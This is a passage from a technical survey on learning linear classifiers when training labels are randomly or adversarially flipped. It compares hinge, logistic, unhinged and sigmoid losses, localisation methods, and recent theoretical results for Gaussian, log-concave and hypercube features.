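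This cancellation depends on every point having the same flip rate. If the labels at some point never flip, its expected loss on the correct side is −λ|s|, which keeps falling as the point gets farther from the boundary. Suppose half of the examples lie at (0, −0.04) with the label −1 and half at (1/2, −1/2) with the label +1, and no label is false. With λ = 10%, the minimiser is roughly (0.96, −0.27). It gives the second group a higher score than a correct classifier could, but misclassifies every example in the first.

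Diakonikolas and colleagues state a theorem that for every decreasing convex loss and any margin M up to about 0.18, there is data with Massart noise on which the minimiser misclassifies a share of at least min{η/(8M), 1/2}. Their proof has two cases, one of which uses clean data like the example above. The other case has a gap, because the weight vector it takes as the minimiser can be shortened to lower the loss. For the hinge loss, the three points give an error of order η/M without relying on that proof.

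Their algorithm avoids this problem by minimising the tuned loss many times. The average loss equals the average of (err(x) − λ) × |s|, where err(x) is the classifier's error rate at x and s is its score. If this average is negative, the classifier's error must be below λ among the points where |s| is above some threshold. The algorithm keeps the predictions for those points and repeats the minimisation on the rest. It returns a list of linear classifiers with an overall error of at most η + ε, and it was the first efficient method for Massart noise that assumes nothing about the features.

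### A condition that makes random flips harmless

The tuned loss needs the noise rate as an input. Some losses cancel uniform random flips without it, namely those that satisfy

φ(z) + φ(−z) = C for every z, where C is a constant.

A flip changes an example's signed score from z to −z, so its expected loss after random flips is

(1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z) = (1 − η)φ(z) + η(C − φ(z)) = (1 − 2η)φ(z) + ηC.

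The flips multiply the average loss by 1 − 2η, which is positive, and add a constant. Neither change affects which classifier has the lowest average loss. This holds for any class of score functions, linear or not.

The zero-one loss satisfies the condition except at a score of exactly zero, so random flips don't change which classifier makes the fewest mistakes, provided no point lies on a classifier's boundary. A ramp loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat elsewhere also satisfies the condition, but like the zero-one loss, it isn't convex.

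A convex loss can satisfy the condition only if it is a straight line. Rearranging the condition gives φ(z) = C − φ(−z). If φ is convex, then φ(−z) is also convex in z, so the right-hand side is concave. This makes φ both convex and concave, so it must be a straight line. If its slope is negative, φ is 1 − z up to scaling and an added constant.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed this loss as a way around Long and Servedio's theorem and named it the unhinged loss. It escapes the theorem because it has no lower limit. Under a convex potential, a correctly labelled example stops pulling once its signed score is large, while its flipped copies keep pulling the other way. Under the unhinged loss, every example pulls equally hard at any score, so the correct majority always wins at each point.

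Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove a converse, that a loss must satisfy the symmetry condition if random flips at every rate are to preserve its ranking of all score functions, including randomised ones. The squared loss is robust in a weaker sense without satisfying this condition. Its sum φ(z) + φ(−z) = 2 + 2z² isn't constant, but random flips only multiply its linear minimiser by 1 − 2η, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit this result to Manwani and Sastry (2013).

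Robustness of this kind doesn't ensure accuracy. On the three points with M = 0.05 and no flips, the squared loss has its minimum at about (1.13, 2.10). The classifier with these weights misclassifies the penalisers, because the squared loss penalises scores above 1 at (1, 0). Its error is 50%, and random flips leave that unchanged. The same happens for any M below 1/12.

### The mean of yx

For a linear classifier without an offset, the average unhinged loss is 1 − w·m, where m is the mean of yx over the examples. If we cap the length of w, the minimiser is the longest allowed vector in the direction of m. We can therefore train the classifier without a search, by multiplying each point by its label and taking the average. On average, random flips at rate η < 1/2 multiply m by 1 − 2η, which shortens it but leaves its direction unchanged.

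On Long and Servedio's three points, m = (1/4 + 3M/4, 3M/4) before the flips. The penalisers' score is then proportional to M/4, which is positive, so the classifier is correct for every margin M and every noise rate below 1/2.

A strongly regularised support vector machine gives the same classifier as the unhinged loss. Suppose training minimises the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)|w|², where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the unhinged minimiser is m/λ. If all points lie in the unit ball, m has length at most 1, so for λ ≥ 1 every score lies between −1 and 1. The hinge loss equals 1 − z on this range, and van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that the two minimisers coincide. For smooth convex potentials, the direction of the minimiser approaches that of m as λ grows, because the scores shrink towards zero, where the loss is nearly linear.

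They tested this on samples of 800 examples drawn from the three points, with almost no penalty on large weights. The table gives the average error over 125 trials. The t-logistic loss is a non-convex variant of the logistic loss.

| Labels flipped | Hinge | t-logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
| 40% | 42% | 22% | 0% |
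| 49% | 47% | 39% | 34% |

The paper gives M = 1/2 for this experiment, which puts the puller far outside the unit ball. At that value, the exact hinge minimiser labels all three points correctly at any noise rate below 1/2. The hinge errors therefore probably come from a smaller M, or from training that stopped before reaching the minimum.

The results on real data were mixed. With 40% of labels flipped in the iris data, the unhinged loss had an error of 13% and the hinge loss 35%. On another data set with clean labels, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% and the hinge loss 5%. The unhinged loss had the lower error there only once 20% of the labels were flipped.

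### Clean data that defeats the unhinged loss

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, explain how the unhinged loss can do badly even without noise. All the labels in their example are +1 and correct:

- A quarter of the examples lie at (1, 0).
- A quarter lie at (M, √(1 − M²)), near the top of the unit circle.
- Half lie at (M, −2M), close to the origin.

The score x₁ labels every point correctly with margin M. At M = 0.05, the mean of yx is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the third group a score of 0.05 × (0.29 − 2 × 0.20), or about −0.006. The unhinged minimiser therefore gets that half of the data wrong, so its accuracy is no better than random guessing. The same happens for every M below 0.0901. Random flips don't raise the error, so the loss is still robust in van Rooyen and colleagues' sense.

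This happens because the unhinged loss rewards extra distance on examples that the classifier already gets right. The group near the top of the circle keeps pushing the second weight up even after the classifier labels that group correctly. The hinge loss gives no reward for signed scores above 1, and minimising it classifies all of this data correctly. For margins below 0.09, the unhinged loss with capped weights therefore cannot guarantee an error below 50%, even at ν = 0.

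The unhinged loss is also useless for boosting because its slope is constant. Boosting usually raises the weight of misclassified examples so that the next round focuses on them. With the unhinged loss the weights never change, so the algorithm can choose the same feature every round. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss often does reasonably well on natural data, which they relate to its similarity to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that models each class as a round Gaussian.

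The cancellation also fails when the flip rate varies between inputs. Awasthi and colleagues study the mean of yx as a learning method on data distributed equally in all directions. If the true label is the sign of x₁, and labels flip with probability η only where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, the mean tilts towards the second axis by an angle whose tangent is η/(1 − η). At η = 10%, the tilt is 6.3 degrees. In two dimensions, this raises the error on the noisy labels from 5% to 7.8%, and more data doesn't lower it.

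Adversarial flips can do much more harm. On the original four points, the two false examples each have yx = −1 and the true ones have yx = M, so the mean is

(1 − ν)M − ν.

This is negative when M < ν/(1 − ν), the same threshold as for the other losses. Symmetry doesn't help here because the false labels are all at the far points, where there are no correctly labelled copies to cancel them.

### Is the loss or the linear class to blame?

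Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the failure Long and Servedio proved comes from using linear classifiers, not from the loss or the algorithm. Many earlier papers had taken the result to mean that convex losses cannot cope with label noise.

Their 2022 preprint, *What killed the Convex Booster?*, gives the full argument. They first show that linear classifiers can still fail when the convex loss treats the two labels differently. They then introduce ModaBoost, a boosting algorithm that minimises the same convex losses over models such as linear classifiers, decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules. On the three noisy points, the linear version fails when the margin is below some value, while the trees and nearest-neighbour rules label every clean example correctly.

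A tree succeeds because each leaf has its own score. If a share p of the true labels in a leaf are +1, the share after flipping each label with probability η is η + (1 − 2η)p, which is above 1/2 exactly when p is. So with a symmetric loss such as the logistic, each leaf predicts the same label as it would without noise. A linear classifier can't change its score at one point without changing it at others.

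The true labels of the three points are all +1, so a tree with a single leaf classifies them correctly, and so does a linear classifier with an offset. The mirrored version of the data is a fairer test, because a constant prediction gets half of it wrong. Trees also classify this version correctly, since one split on the sign of x₁ separates the true labels.

The claim about trees is therefore right, but the loss is still partly responsible for the failure. Linear classifiers also get the three points right if we minimise the zero-one error or the unhinged loss instead. The failure needs both a restricted class and a loss that heavily penalises mistakes far from the boundary without rewarding correct classifications far from it. Long and Servedio made a similar point in 2008. Their example forces a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas a learner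 free to use any function could keep the loss on every error small. The 2010 paper also describes boosting algorithms that combine weak classifiers in a branching structure and tolerate random flips at any rate below 1/2.

The two sides agree on the mathematics and differ mainly over what to change. Mansour and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to prefer linear classifiers, such as simplicity and interpretability. They write that when those reasons apply, changing the loss and perhaps giving up convexity "might just be a requirement".

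Switching to a richer class can also lead the classifier to learn false labels, though the three-point example doesn't show this. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data covers the whole domain, so they don't study errors on new points. With only three locations, every leaf contains many copies of each point, and the majority label is almost certain to be right. In spam filtering, nearly every email is different, and a rule that gives each email the label of the nearest training email also repeats the false labels. Averaging out the flips requires many examples in each region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of features.

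## Corrupted labels when the features are Gaussian or similarly spread out

In most of the data sets so far, the points lie in a few tight clusters, which real features rarely do. When features are spread smoothly in every direction, as Gaussian features are, convex losses still fail, but usually by much less. How badly they fail then depends on how far out the points reach and, for logistic regression, also on how smoothly the density varies.

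### Spread-out features have no margin

A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between features. Shifting and rescaling can bring almost any data into this form. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Its density then has a single peak and falls off at least exponentially. Gaussian distributions are log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex body. The density of a heavy-tailed distribution falls more slowly, like a power of the distance. For an s-heavy-tailed distribution in the plane, the share of points beyond distance r shrinks like 1/r^s, and s must exceed 2 for the variance to be finite.

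None of these distributions has a margin, because some points lie arbitrarily close to any boundary through the centre. With Gaussian features, a fraction of about 0.8γ of the points lies within a small distance γ of the boundary. If we count those points as corrupted, as the margin condition requires, the hinge bound (B + 1)ν is never below about 80%. We therefore need different arguments. From here on, ν is the lowest zero-one error of any linear classifier.

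### False labels far from the centre

Diakonikolas and colleagues show in their 2020 paper on non-convex training that no convex loss brings the error down to a constant multiple of ν, even for Gaussian features. The adversary only needs to corrupt the labels of points far from the origin, and the same false labels work against every convex loss that never increases with the signed score.

We can calculate the damage in a slightly simplified version of their construction. The points lie in the plane, with a density that depends only on the distance r from the origin. The true label is +1 above the horizontal axis and −1 below it. Beyond some distance Z, the adversary changes the labels to +1 right of the vertical axis and −1 left of it. Half of the labels beyond Z are then false, so the adversary corrupts a share ν of all labels by choosing Z so that a share 2ν of the points lie beyond it.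 The true rule still has the lowest error, ν.

Now take a weight vector of length ρ that leans to the right of vertical by an angle α. Because the density is the same in every direction, turning the weights has the same effect on the loss as turning the labels the other way, and that only changes the labels of points on the dividing lines. A near point on the horizontal axis has a score of size ρr sin α, and a larger tilt makes the classifier get it wrong. A far point on the vertical axis has a score of size ρr cos α, and a larger tilt makes the classifier agree with its label. Let D(t) = φ(−t) − φ(t) be the extra loss from getting a point wrong at a score of size t. At the minimum, these effects balance:

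total of D(ρr sin α) over the near points = total of D(ρr cos α) over the far points.

For the logistic loss, D(t) is exactly t. For the squared loss it is 4t and for the linear loss 2t, so ρ cancels and all three give the same tilt:

tan α = (total distance of the far points)/(total distance of the near points).

The classifier disagrees with the true rule on a fraction α/π of the points, and its error on the given labels is ν + (1 − 4ν)α/π. For Gaussian features and ν = 1%, Z is about 2.8. The next table gives the result for each loss.

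| Loss | Tilt | Error on the given labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.6° | 1.9% |
| Logistic, squared and linear | 3.0° | 2.6% |
| Squared hinge | 4.6° | 3.5% |
| Exponential | 12° | 7.5% |

The ranking resembles the worst-case ranking with a margin, but the errors are much smaller. Near points surround the origin, so even a small tilt of the boundary misclassifies some of them, and the far points can't turn it by much.

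### Why no convex loss avoids the tilt

The hinge loss does best in the table because its D(t) rises with slope 2 up to t = 1 and with slope 1 after that. Far points therefore have about half as much influence, relative to points near the boundary, as they do under the logistic loss. No convex loss that never increases can improve on this by much. Convexity implies that D(a) is at most (2a/b)D(b) whenever a is smaller than b. If we compare each near point with a far point at distance Z, the balance equation gives

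tan α ≥ νZ/(average distance of a point from the origin).

For Gaussian features at ν = 1%, this means an error of at least 1.7% for any such loss.

The bound also explains the geometry in the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues. A classifier with an error of at most a constant times ν must lie within an angle of order ν of the true one, so all the near-optimal classifiers lie in a narrow cone. The corrupted labels on far points tilt the minimum by an angle of order νZ. Since Z grows as ν shrinks, the minimum falls outside the cone once ν is small enough, so the gradient of the loss is nonzero everywhere inside the cone.

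The remaining step is to determine how far out the adversary can find a share 2ν of the points. Z is of order √log(1/ν) for Gaussian features, log(1/ν) for log-concave features with exponential tails, and ν^(−1/s) for s-heavy-tailed features. Multiplying Z by ν gives the lower bounds that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove. The table shows these rates without their constants, next to the actual error of the logistic minimiser on the data just described.

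| Features | Rate for any convex loss | Rate at ν = 1% | Rate at ν = 0.01% | Logistic error at ν = 1% | Logistic error at ν = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ν√ln(1/ν) | 2.1% | 0.030% | 2.6% | 0.032% |
| Log-concave, exponential tails | ν ln(1/ν) | 4.6% | 0.092% | 3.3% | 0.049% |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | ν^(2/3) | 4.6% | 0.22% | 6.3% | 0.26% |

For Gaussian features, the result matters more in theory than in practice. The logistic error is 2.6 times ν when ν, the share of false labels, is 1%, and 3.2 times ν when it is 0.01%. It would reach ten times ν only when ν is around 10⁻⁶⁸. The effect is much larger with heavy-tailed features, for which the error is already 26 times ν at ν = 0.01%.

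### A bounded loss

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up convexity. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and minimise the sigmoid loss

φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(z/σ)),

a smoothed version of the zero-one loss. It falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a range of a few σ around zero. A false label three units from the boundary costs about 1, and so does one thirty units away. An example's pull on the weights is largest at the boundary and shrinks exponentially on both sides.

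On the circular data, D(t) = tanh(t/(2σ)), which never exceeds 1, so the total for the far points is at most their share of the data, 2ν, however far out they lie. When the features are Gaussian, with ν = 1% and σ = 0.1, the tilt is only 0.2 degrees and the error is 1.1%.

If σ is very small, only points very close to the current boundary affect the gradient, and an adversary with a budget of ν may be able to corrupt all of them. If σ is large, the gradient can vanish at classifiers far from the best one. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when σ is at least a certain constant times ν, the gradient can vanish only within an angle of order σ of the best classifier or of its exact reverse. With σ proportional to ν, the error is at most a constant times ν, plus a small ε. This holds for Gaussian, log-concave and many heavy-tailed features.

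The loss isn't convex, but at every point where descent can stop, either the classifier or its reverse is good. Since ν is unknown, the algorithm tries a grid of values for σ and keeps the classifier with the fewest mistakes on fresh examples. It needs about d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants in the proof are so poor that, for Gaussian features, the central lemma is nontrivial only when fewer than about one label in four billion is false. The calculation on the circular data suggests that the method works at much higher rates of false labels, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

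### An upper bound of order √ν

The lower bounds do not settle how badly a convex loss can do on spread-out features. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) gave the first guarantee for gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss with adversarial label noise. The proof replaces the margin with a soft margin, a bound on the share of points within each distance γ of the boundary. For isotropic log-concave features, that share is at most 2γ.

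The argument is easiest to follow for the hinge loss. Suppose no point lies further than R from the origin, and give the best classifier a weight vector of length 1/γ. Its average hinge loss has two sources:

- **False labels** make up a share ν of the examples and cost at most 1 + R/γ each.
- **Correctly labelled points within γ of the boundary** make up a share of at most 2γ and cost at most 1 each.

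All other points cost nothing. As in the margin bound, the minimiser's error is at most this total, so

error ≤ ν(1 + R/γ) + 2γ.

A small γ makes the loss on false labels large, and a large γ puts too many points inside the soft margin. The bound is smallest at γ = √(νR/2), where it equals ν + √(8νR), so the error is at most of order √ν. Frei and colleagues obtain the same order for the logistic loss, up to logarithmic factors, and extend it to unbounded features whose tails fall at least exponentially. The same calculation gives order ν^(1/3) for the squared hinge loss, because the loss on a false label can then be as large as (1 + R/γ)².

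For Gaussian features, we can replace R with the actual distances of the worst-placed points. The upper bound for the hinge loss is then about 22% at ν = 1% and 2.6% at ν = 0.01%. The circular data gave errors of 1.9% and 0.02%, so a large gap remained between the bound and the known failures.

### Data on which logistic regression reaches √ν

Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, showed that minimising the logistic loss can give an error of order √ν. Their example is a distribution in the plane that, after rescaling to unit variance, meets the usual conditions for well-behaved features. The true label is the sign of x₁, and the data has four parts.

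| Part | Position | Share | Share at ν = 0.01% | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False squares | Around (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | ν | 0.01% | False |
| Strips | Width √ν and height 1, along the boundary at the upper right and lower left | 2√ν | 2% | True |
| Outer squares | Around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | About (2/3)√ν | 0.67% | True |
| Disc | Spread evenly over the unit disc | The rest | 97.3% | True |

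With the disc alone, the weight vector would grow without limit in the correct direction, since longer weights keep reducing the loss on correctly classified points. The false squares stop this growth at a length of order 1/√ν. At that length, the points in the strips have signed scores of only one or two, so their logistic loss still affects the weights even though the classifier gets them right. Both strips increase the second weight, because the label and x₂ are both positive in the upper-right strip and both negative in the lower-left strip.

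This pull has a total strength of order √ν. The disc resists a tilt with a force proportional to the angle, so the forces balance at an angle of order √ν. The false labels hardly turn the classifier directly, but they keep the weights short, which leaves the correctly labelled strips with enough pull to tilt it. The outer squares serve only to give both features the same variance.

The theorem holds for ν up to 1% and gives an error of at least √ν/(60π). This bound exceeds ν, which is a trivial lower bound for any linear classifier, only when ν is below about 0.003%. At ν = 0.01%, the bound is just 0.005%. But the proof is loose, and solving the balance equations numerically at this ν gives a tilt of about half a degree and an error of 0.28%, which is 28 times ν and about nine times the logistic error on the Gaussian data at the same ν.

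### When the density is smooth

The strips put a sharp jump in the density right next to the boundary. Ji and colleagues prove that logistic regression does much better if the density can't change abruptly around a circle. They require that, in every two-dimensional projection, the densities at two points on the same circle of radius r differ by at most κ(r) times the angle between the points. For Gaussian features, κ is zero.

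The proof compares the minimiser with a weight vector of the same length, ρ, in the best direction. Let α be the angle between them. The difference in their average losses has three parts:

- The minimiser can gain at most order ραν by fitting false labels.
- It loses at least order ρα² on the true labels it gets wrong because of the tilt.
- The logistic loss also differs slightly on points that both classifiers get right. With a smooth density, this difference is at most of order α/ρ.

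The loss can't exceed the gains, so α is at most of order ν + 1/ρ². The minimiser's weight vector has length at least of order 1/√ν, so 1/ρ² is at most of order ν. The error is therefore at most a constant times ν for bounded features, with a few extra logarithmic factors for features with exponential tails. Without the smoothness condition, the third part can be as large as order 1/ρ even at a small angle. The same comparison then shows only that α² is at most of order 1/ρ², which gives a bound of order √ν again.

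### A second training phase

Because the problem comes from points the classifier already gets right, Ji and colleagues add a second phase with a loss that is zero on those points. They use the Perceptron loss, max(0, −z), which they call the hinge loss. Elsewhere in this report, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), which also penalises correctly classified points whose signed score z is below 1.

Setting all the weights to zero minimises the perceptron loss but gives a useless classifier. In the first phase, logistic regression finds a unit vector v within an angle of order √ν of the best direction. The second phase searches only among weight vectors w with w·v ≥ 1, which rules out zero and keeps the problem convex. It starts at v, adds a small multiple of yx after each mistake, and moves the weights back into the allowed region whenever they leave it.

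For bounded features, the best classifier found during training has an expected error of at most order ν + ε, with no smoothness condition. For features with exponential tails, the bound is of order ν log(1/ν) + ε. This takes about d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε⁴ for the sigmoid method, and requires no search over σ.

On the four-part data at ν = 0.01%, the strips stop influencing the classifier in the second phase, and the error falls from 0.28% to about 0.02%. The second phase does not help on the circular data. D(t) is t for the perceptron loss, as it is for the logistic loss, so the far false labels tilt the classifier by the same angle. Ji and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number of convex steps can remove the remaining logarithmic factor.

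### Localisation

An older method does remove it, but the number of convex steps grows with the accuracy. The algorithm in the localisation paper by Awasthi and colleagues trains with the hinge loss over and over, each time on points closer to the current boundary. It starts from any weight vector within 90 degrees of the true one. Each round then has four steps:

1. Keep only the examples within distance b of the current boundary.
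2. Minimise the rescaled hinge loss max(0, 1 − z/τ) on them, where τ is proportional to b.
3. Allow only weight vectors close to the current one.
4. Scale the result to length 1, and shrink b, τ and the allowed region by a constant factor.

If the fraction of false labels is below a constant times ε, then after about log(1/ε) rounds the classifier disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of the points. This holds for all isotropic log-concave feature distributions when the true boundary passes through the origin.

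The method can discard points away from the boundary with little effect, because every classifier still under consideration gives nearly all of them the same label. Inside the band, an error rate of, say, 10% is good enough, since the band contains only a small part of the data. But false labels can make up a larger share of the band as it shrinks. Suppose 0.1% of all labels are false and the features are Gaussian. A band reaching 0.1 to each side of the boundary contains about 8% of the points, so at most about 1.25% of its labels are false. If the band reaches only 0.01 to each side, up to about 12.5% of its labels can be false. The method has to stop shrinking the band before too many of its labels are false, which is why its final error is a multiple of ν.

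The third step is needed because a point with a false label can be inside the band but still lie far out along the boundary, where a small rotation of the weight vector changes its score a lot. Awasthi and colleagues show that, for weight vectors close to the current one, the typical score within the band is of the same order as the band's width. The false labels then add only a limited amount to the rescaled hinge loss. They note that without localisation, minimising a suitably scaled hinge loss tolerates malicious noise only up to a rate of order ε²/√d.

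Under malicious noise, the adversary chooses the points as well as their labels, so it could place a few points inside the band but very far from the origin, and these would dominate the loss. To prevent this, before each round the algorithm gives lower weight to examples that make the variance unusually large in directions close to the current weight vector. With this change, it also tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do.

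The sigmoid loss does something similar in a single objective, since a small σ concentrates the pull on points near the current boundary.

### Boundaries away from the centre

Until recently, the guarantees of order ν for general log-concave features covered only boundaries through the origin. Other boundaries are harder when one class is rare. If only 1% of emails are spam and 0.1% of all labels are false, the false labels could amount to a tenth of the spam class.

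Zheng (2026) solved this problem in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* with an algorithm that returns a linear classifier with error at most Cν + ε, for a universal constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. It works for any boundary and any log-concave features with a density, and doesn't require knowing their mean or covariance. Earlier methods achieved error of order ν for arbitrary boundaries only when the features were Gaussian. For general log-concave features, their error was roughly of order √ν.

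Zheng first estimates the mean and covariance of the rare class with a method that tolerates false labels. Zheng then minimises a convex function of the features to find a region that contains much of the rare class and is only a constant factor larger than that class. The two classes are of comparable size within this region, and shifting the origin reduces the task to one that the sigmoid loss can handle.

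If the rare class makes up a share p of the data, looking only at the region can raise the share of false labels by a factor of order 1/p. But Zheng proves that if a classifier is accurate enough on the region, the share of all points where it disagrees with the best classifier is only of order p times the share within the region, so the two factors cancel.

### The cost of a smaller constant

All these methods leave a constant in front of ν. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) studies how small the constant can be for log-concave features, in a variant of the problem that it calls partial learning. It achieves an error of (1 + c)ν + ε for any c > 0, but the running time includes d raised to the power exp(O(1/c⁴)). Even at c = 1/2 and with the hidden constant set to 1, that exponent is about nine million. Achieving an error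 of order ν takes much less computation, and the algorithm for it uses only the first four moments of the features.

Removing the constant entirely is expensive even for Gaussian features. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, give the fastest known algorithm that returns a linear classifier with an error of at most ν + ε. It runs in time

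d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5).

The previous best running time had exponents of 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the first term of the new running time is still about 100^100, or 10^200, if the hidden constant is 1. Much of this running time is probably unavoidable, because any algorithm that uses only statistical averages of the data takes time at least d^Ω(1/ε²).

The algorithm minimises the logistic loss over polynomial scores of degree about 1/ε² instead of linear ones. It uses the resulting polynomial only to find the few directions in which the labels really vary, then searches through the linear classifiers that use those directions, counting their mistakes directly. The logistic loss works well here because its slope is bounded. With the squared loss, which the previous method used, the polynomial needs a degree of about 1/ε⁴.

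### Features with only two values

Many real features are discrete. A spam filter may record only whether each word occurs in an email, which places every example at a corner of a hypercube with coordinates +1 and −1. Even if all corners are equally likely, arguments that assume a smooth density can fail. The classifier with score x₁ has no points within distance 1 of its boundary, while the classifier with score x₁ + x₂ has half of the points exactly on its boundary. Narrowing a band around such boundaries therefore doesn't gradually reduce the fraction of points inside it.

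Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, found the first method for this setting whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Earlier methods took time that grew faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. The new algorithm begins by finding the features most strongly correlated with the label. There are then two cases, and it tries both:

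- **A few features nearly determine the label.** Linear programming can then fit a classifier on those features alone. The sample it needs is so small that it probably contains no false labels.
- **Many features with small weights also matter.** Their combined contribution then looks almost Gaussian. The algorithm first estimates the few large weights from a small sample, treating the rest as Gaussian noise, and then finds the small weights by minimising a rescaled hinge loss.

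The second case shows where the hinge loss works on discrete data. Scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, and suppose the sum of their fourth powers is at most ε². With equal weights and ε = 0.1, this means at least 100 features. If the best such classifier has error ν, minimising max(0, 1 − z/ε) gives an error of at most a constant times

(ν/ε) log(1/ε) + ε.

When the weights are even enough to allow ε = √ν, this is of order √ν log(1/ν), almost the same as the soft-margin bound for log-concave features.

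The full algorithm has a much weaker guarantee, with an error of order ν^(1/25) + ε. Ignoring constants, ν^(1/25) is below 50% only if ν is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and it reaches 10% at ν = 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that a better exponent may be possible. The result shows that polynomial time is enough in principle, even when an adversary replaces whole examples.

Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, drop the assumption that all corners are equally likely and compare their learner with the linear classifier that does best after each feature flips at random with a small probability σ. This is a weaker target when the best classifier depends on fragile details, such as the exact value of one feature. Their method allows any distribution on the corners whose tails fall somewhat faster than exponentially. The running time is d raised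 to a power that is polynomial in 1/(σε). The output is the sign of a polynomial rather than a linear classifier.

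## When the hinge loss tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels

In the worst-case data sets with a margin, the false labels sit on points far from the centre that all pull the weights in the same direction. Talwar notes that support vector machines often tolerate bad labels in practice, and looks for conditions on the data that rule out these worst cases. Under these conditions, the hinge minimiser still classifies nearly all clean examples correctly when an adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels, even if the margin is small.

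### Two conditions on the data

At most ηn of the n training examples are corrupted, and O is the set of corrupted examples. Some linear classifier labels all the other examples correctly with margin M. Each example includes a constant coordinate, so the classifier needs no separate offset. Training minimises the total hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most B = 1/M.

The first condition says that most clean examples have many clean neighbours. Take any unit vector v and a clean example z with label y. Its pancake is the set of examples (x, y′) with

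|y′(v·x) − y(v·z)| ≤ τ.

If we multiply every point by its label, an example's pancake in direction v is the slab of half-width τ centred on that example and perpendicular to v. The pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean examples. The dense pancakes condition requires that, for every direction v, at least a fraction 1 − β of the clean examples have ρ-dense pancakes.

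The second condition limits how strongly the corrupted examples can pull together:

S(O) = the largest length of Σyx over any subset of O.

Talwar calls this the hereditary sum norm. It is large when many corrupted examples point the same way.

Talwar proves that if τ ≤ M/2 and

(1 − η)ρMn > 2S(O),

then the hinge minimiser gets at most a share β of clean data wrong. Since β depends only on how the clean points are spread, the error can be far below the share of false labels.

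### Balancing the pulls

Under the hinge loss, an example pulls the weights in the direction yx with force 1 if its signed score is below 1, and not at all if it is above 1. Suppose the minimiser w misclassifies a clean example z that has a ρ-dense slab in the direction of w. Then the signed position of z along w is zero or negative, so every example in the slab has a signed position of at most τ ≤ M/2. Since w has length at most 1/M, these examples have signed scores of at most 1/2, so they all pull with force 1.

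Let v* be the unit vector at right angles to the true boundary. Each clean neighbour of z pulls towards v* with a force of at least M, so their combined pull is at least (1 − η)ρMn. No clean example pulls away from v*, and the corrupted ones together can pull away with a force of at most S(O). If the clean pull is larger, moving w towards v* reduces the loss, so w can't be the minimiser.

This settles the case where w is shorter than the cap. If w has the maximum length, the pulls may leave a net force outwards along w, because the cap stops w from growing. Talwar therefore looks at the part of the pull at right angles to w, on the side of v*. Each neighbour still contributes at least √(M² − τ²), which is at least 0.87M. Clean examples can point the other way only if their signed scores are above 1, in which case they don't pull. This step of the written proof assumes that w and v* are less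 than 90 degrees apart. At wider angles the first argument still works, because a force outwards along w has no component towards v*.

This argument depends on the flat part of the hinge loss, so it doesn't cover the unhinged loss. It covers the logistic loss if we make that loss constant above a signed score of 1. For other losses, the amount of corruption the theorem allows is inversely proportional to the loss's steepest slope. The squared hinge loss has slopes of up to 2(B + 1), so at M = 0.02 the theorem allows about a hundredth as much corrupted pull as it does for the hinge loss.

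The proof uses only the fact that w is a minimiser, so it works even when the loss is large. It therefore avoids the (B + 1)ν bound, which relies on the true classifier having a small hinge loss. If 20% of the labels are false, comparing pulls can still guarantee an error below 1%. The best guarantee from comparing losses would be 40%, because the true classifier has an average hinge loss of at least 0.4.

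The argument also applies to weights that only approximately minimise the loss. Talwar adds that the slabs need to be dense only in the direction of the trained weights, which is easier to check on a clean validation set than density in every direction.

### Why flipping labels is a weak attack in high dimension

An adversary who can replace ηn examples can put all the replacements at the same point on the unit sphere, with the same label. Then S(O) = ηn, the largest possible value, and the theorem's guarantee applies only when the corrupted share η is at most about ρM/2.

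An adversary who can only flip labels cannot move the data points. If the points are unit vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, each typically has a component of about 1/√d in any fixed direction, because the squares of its d components add up to 1. The adversary can therefore make the sum of m such vectors only about m/√d long when m is well above d.

The adversary gains little by choosing the points with the largest components in one direction. Suppose there are a million Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions, so that a point's component in any given direction is typically about 0.01. The 10% with the largest components in a chosen direction average about 0.018, so flipping their labels gives a total pull of about 1,800. Replacing 100,000 examples could give a pull of 100,000. Talwar proves that when the features are log-concave with mean zero and variance 1/d in every direction, S(O)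 is at most √m + m log(2n/m)/√d, up to a constant, for the worst choice of m points.

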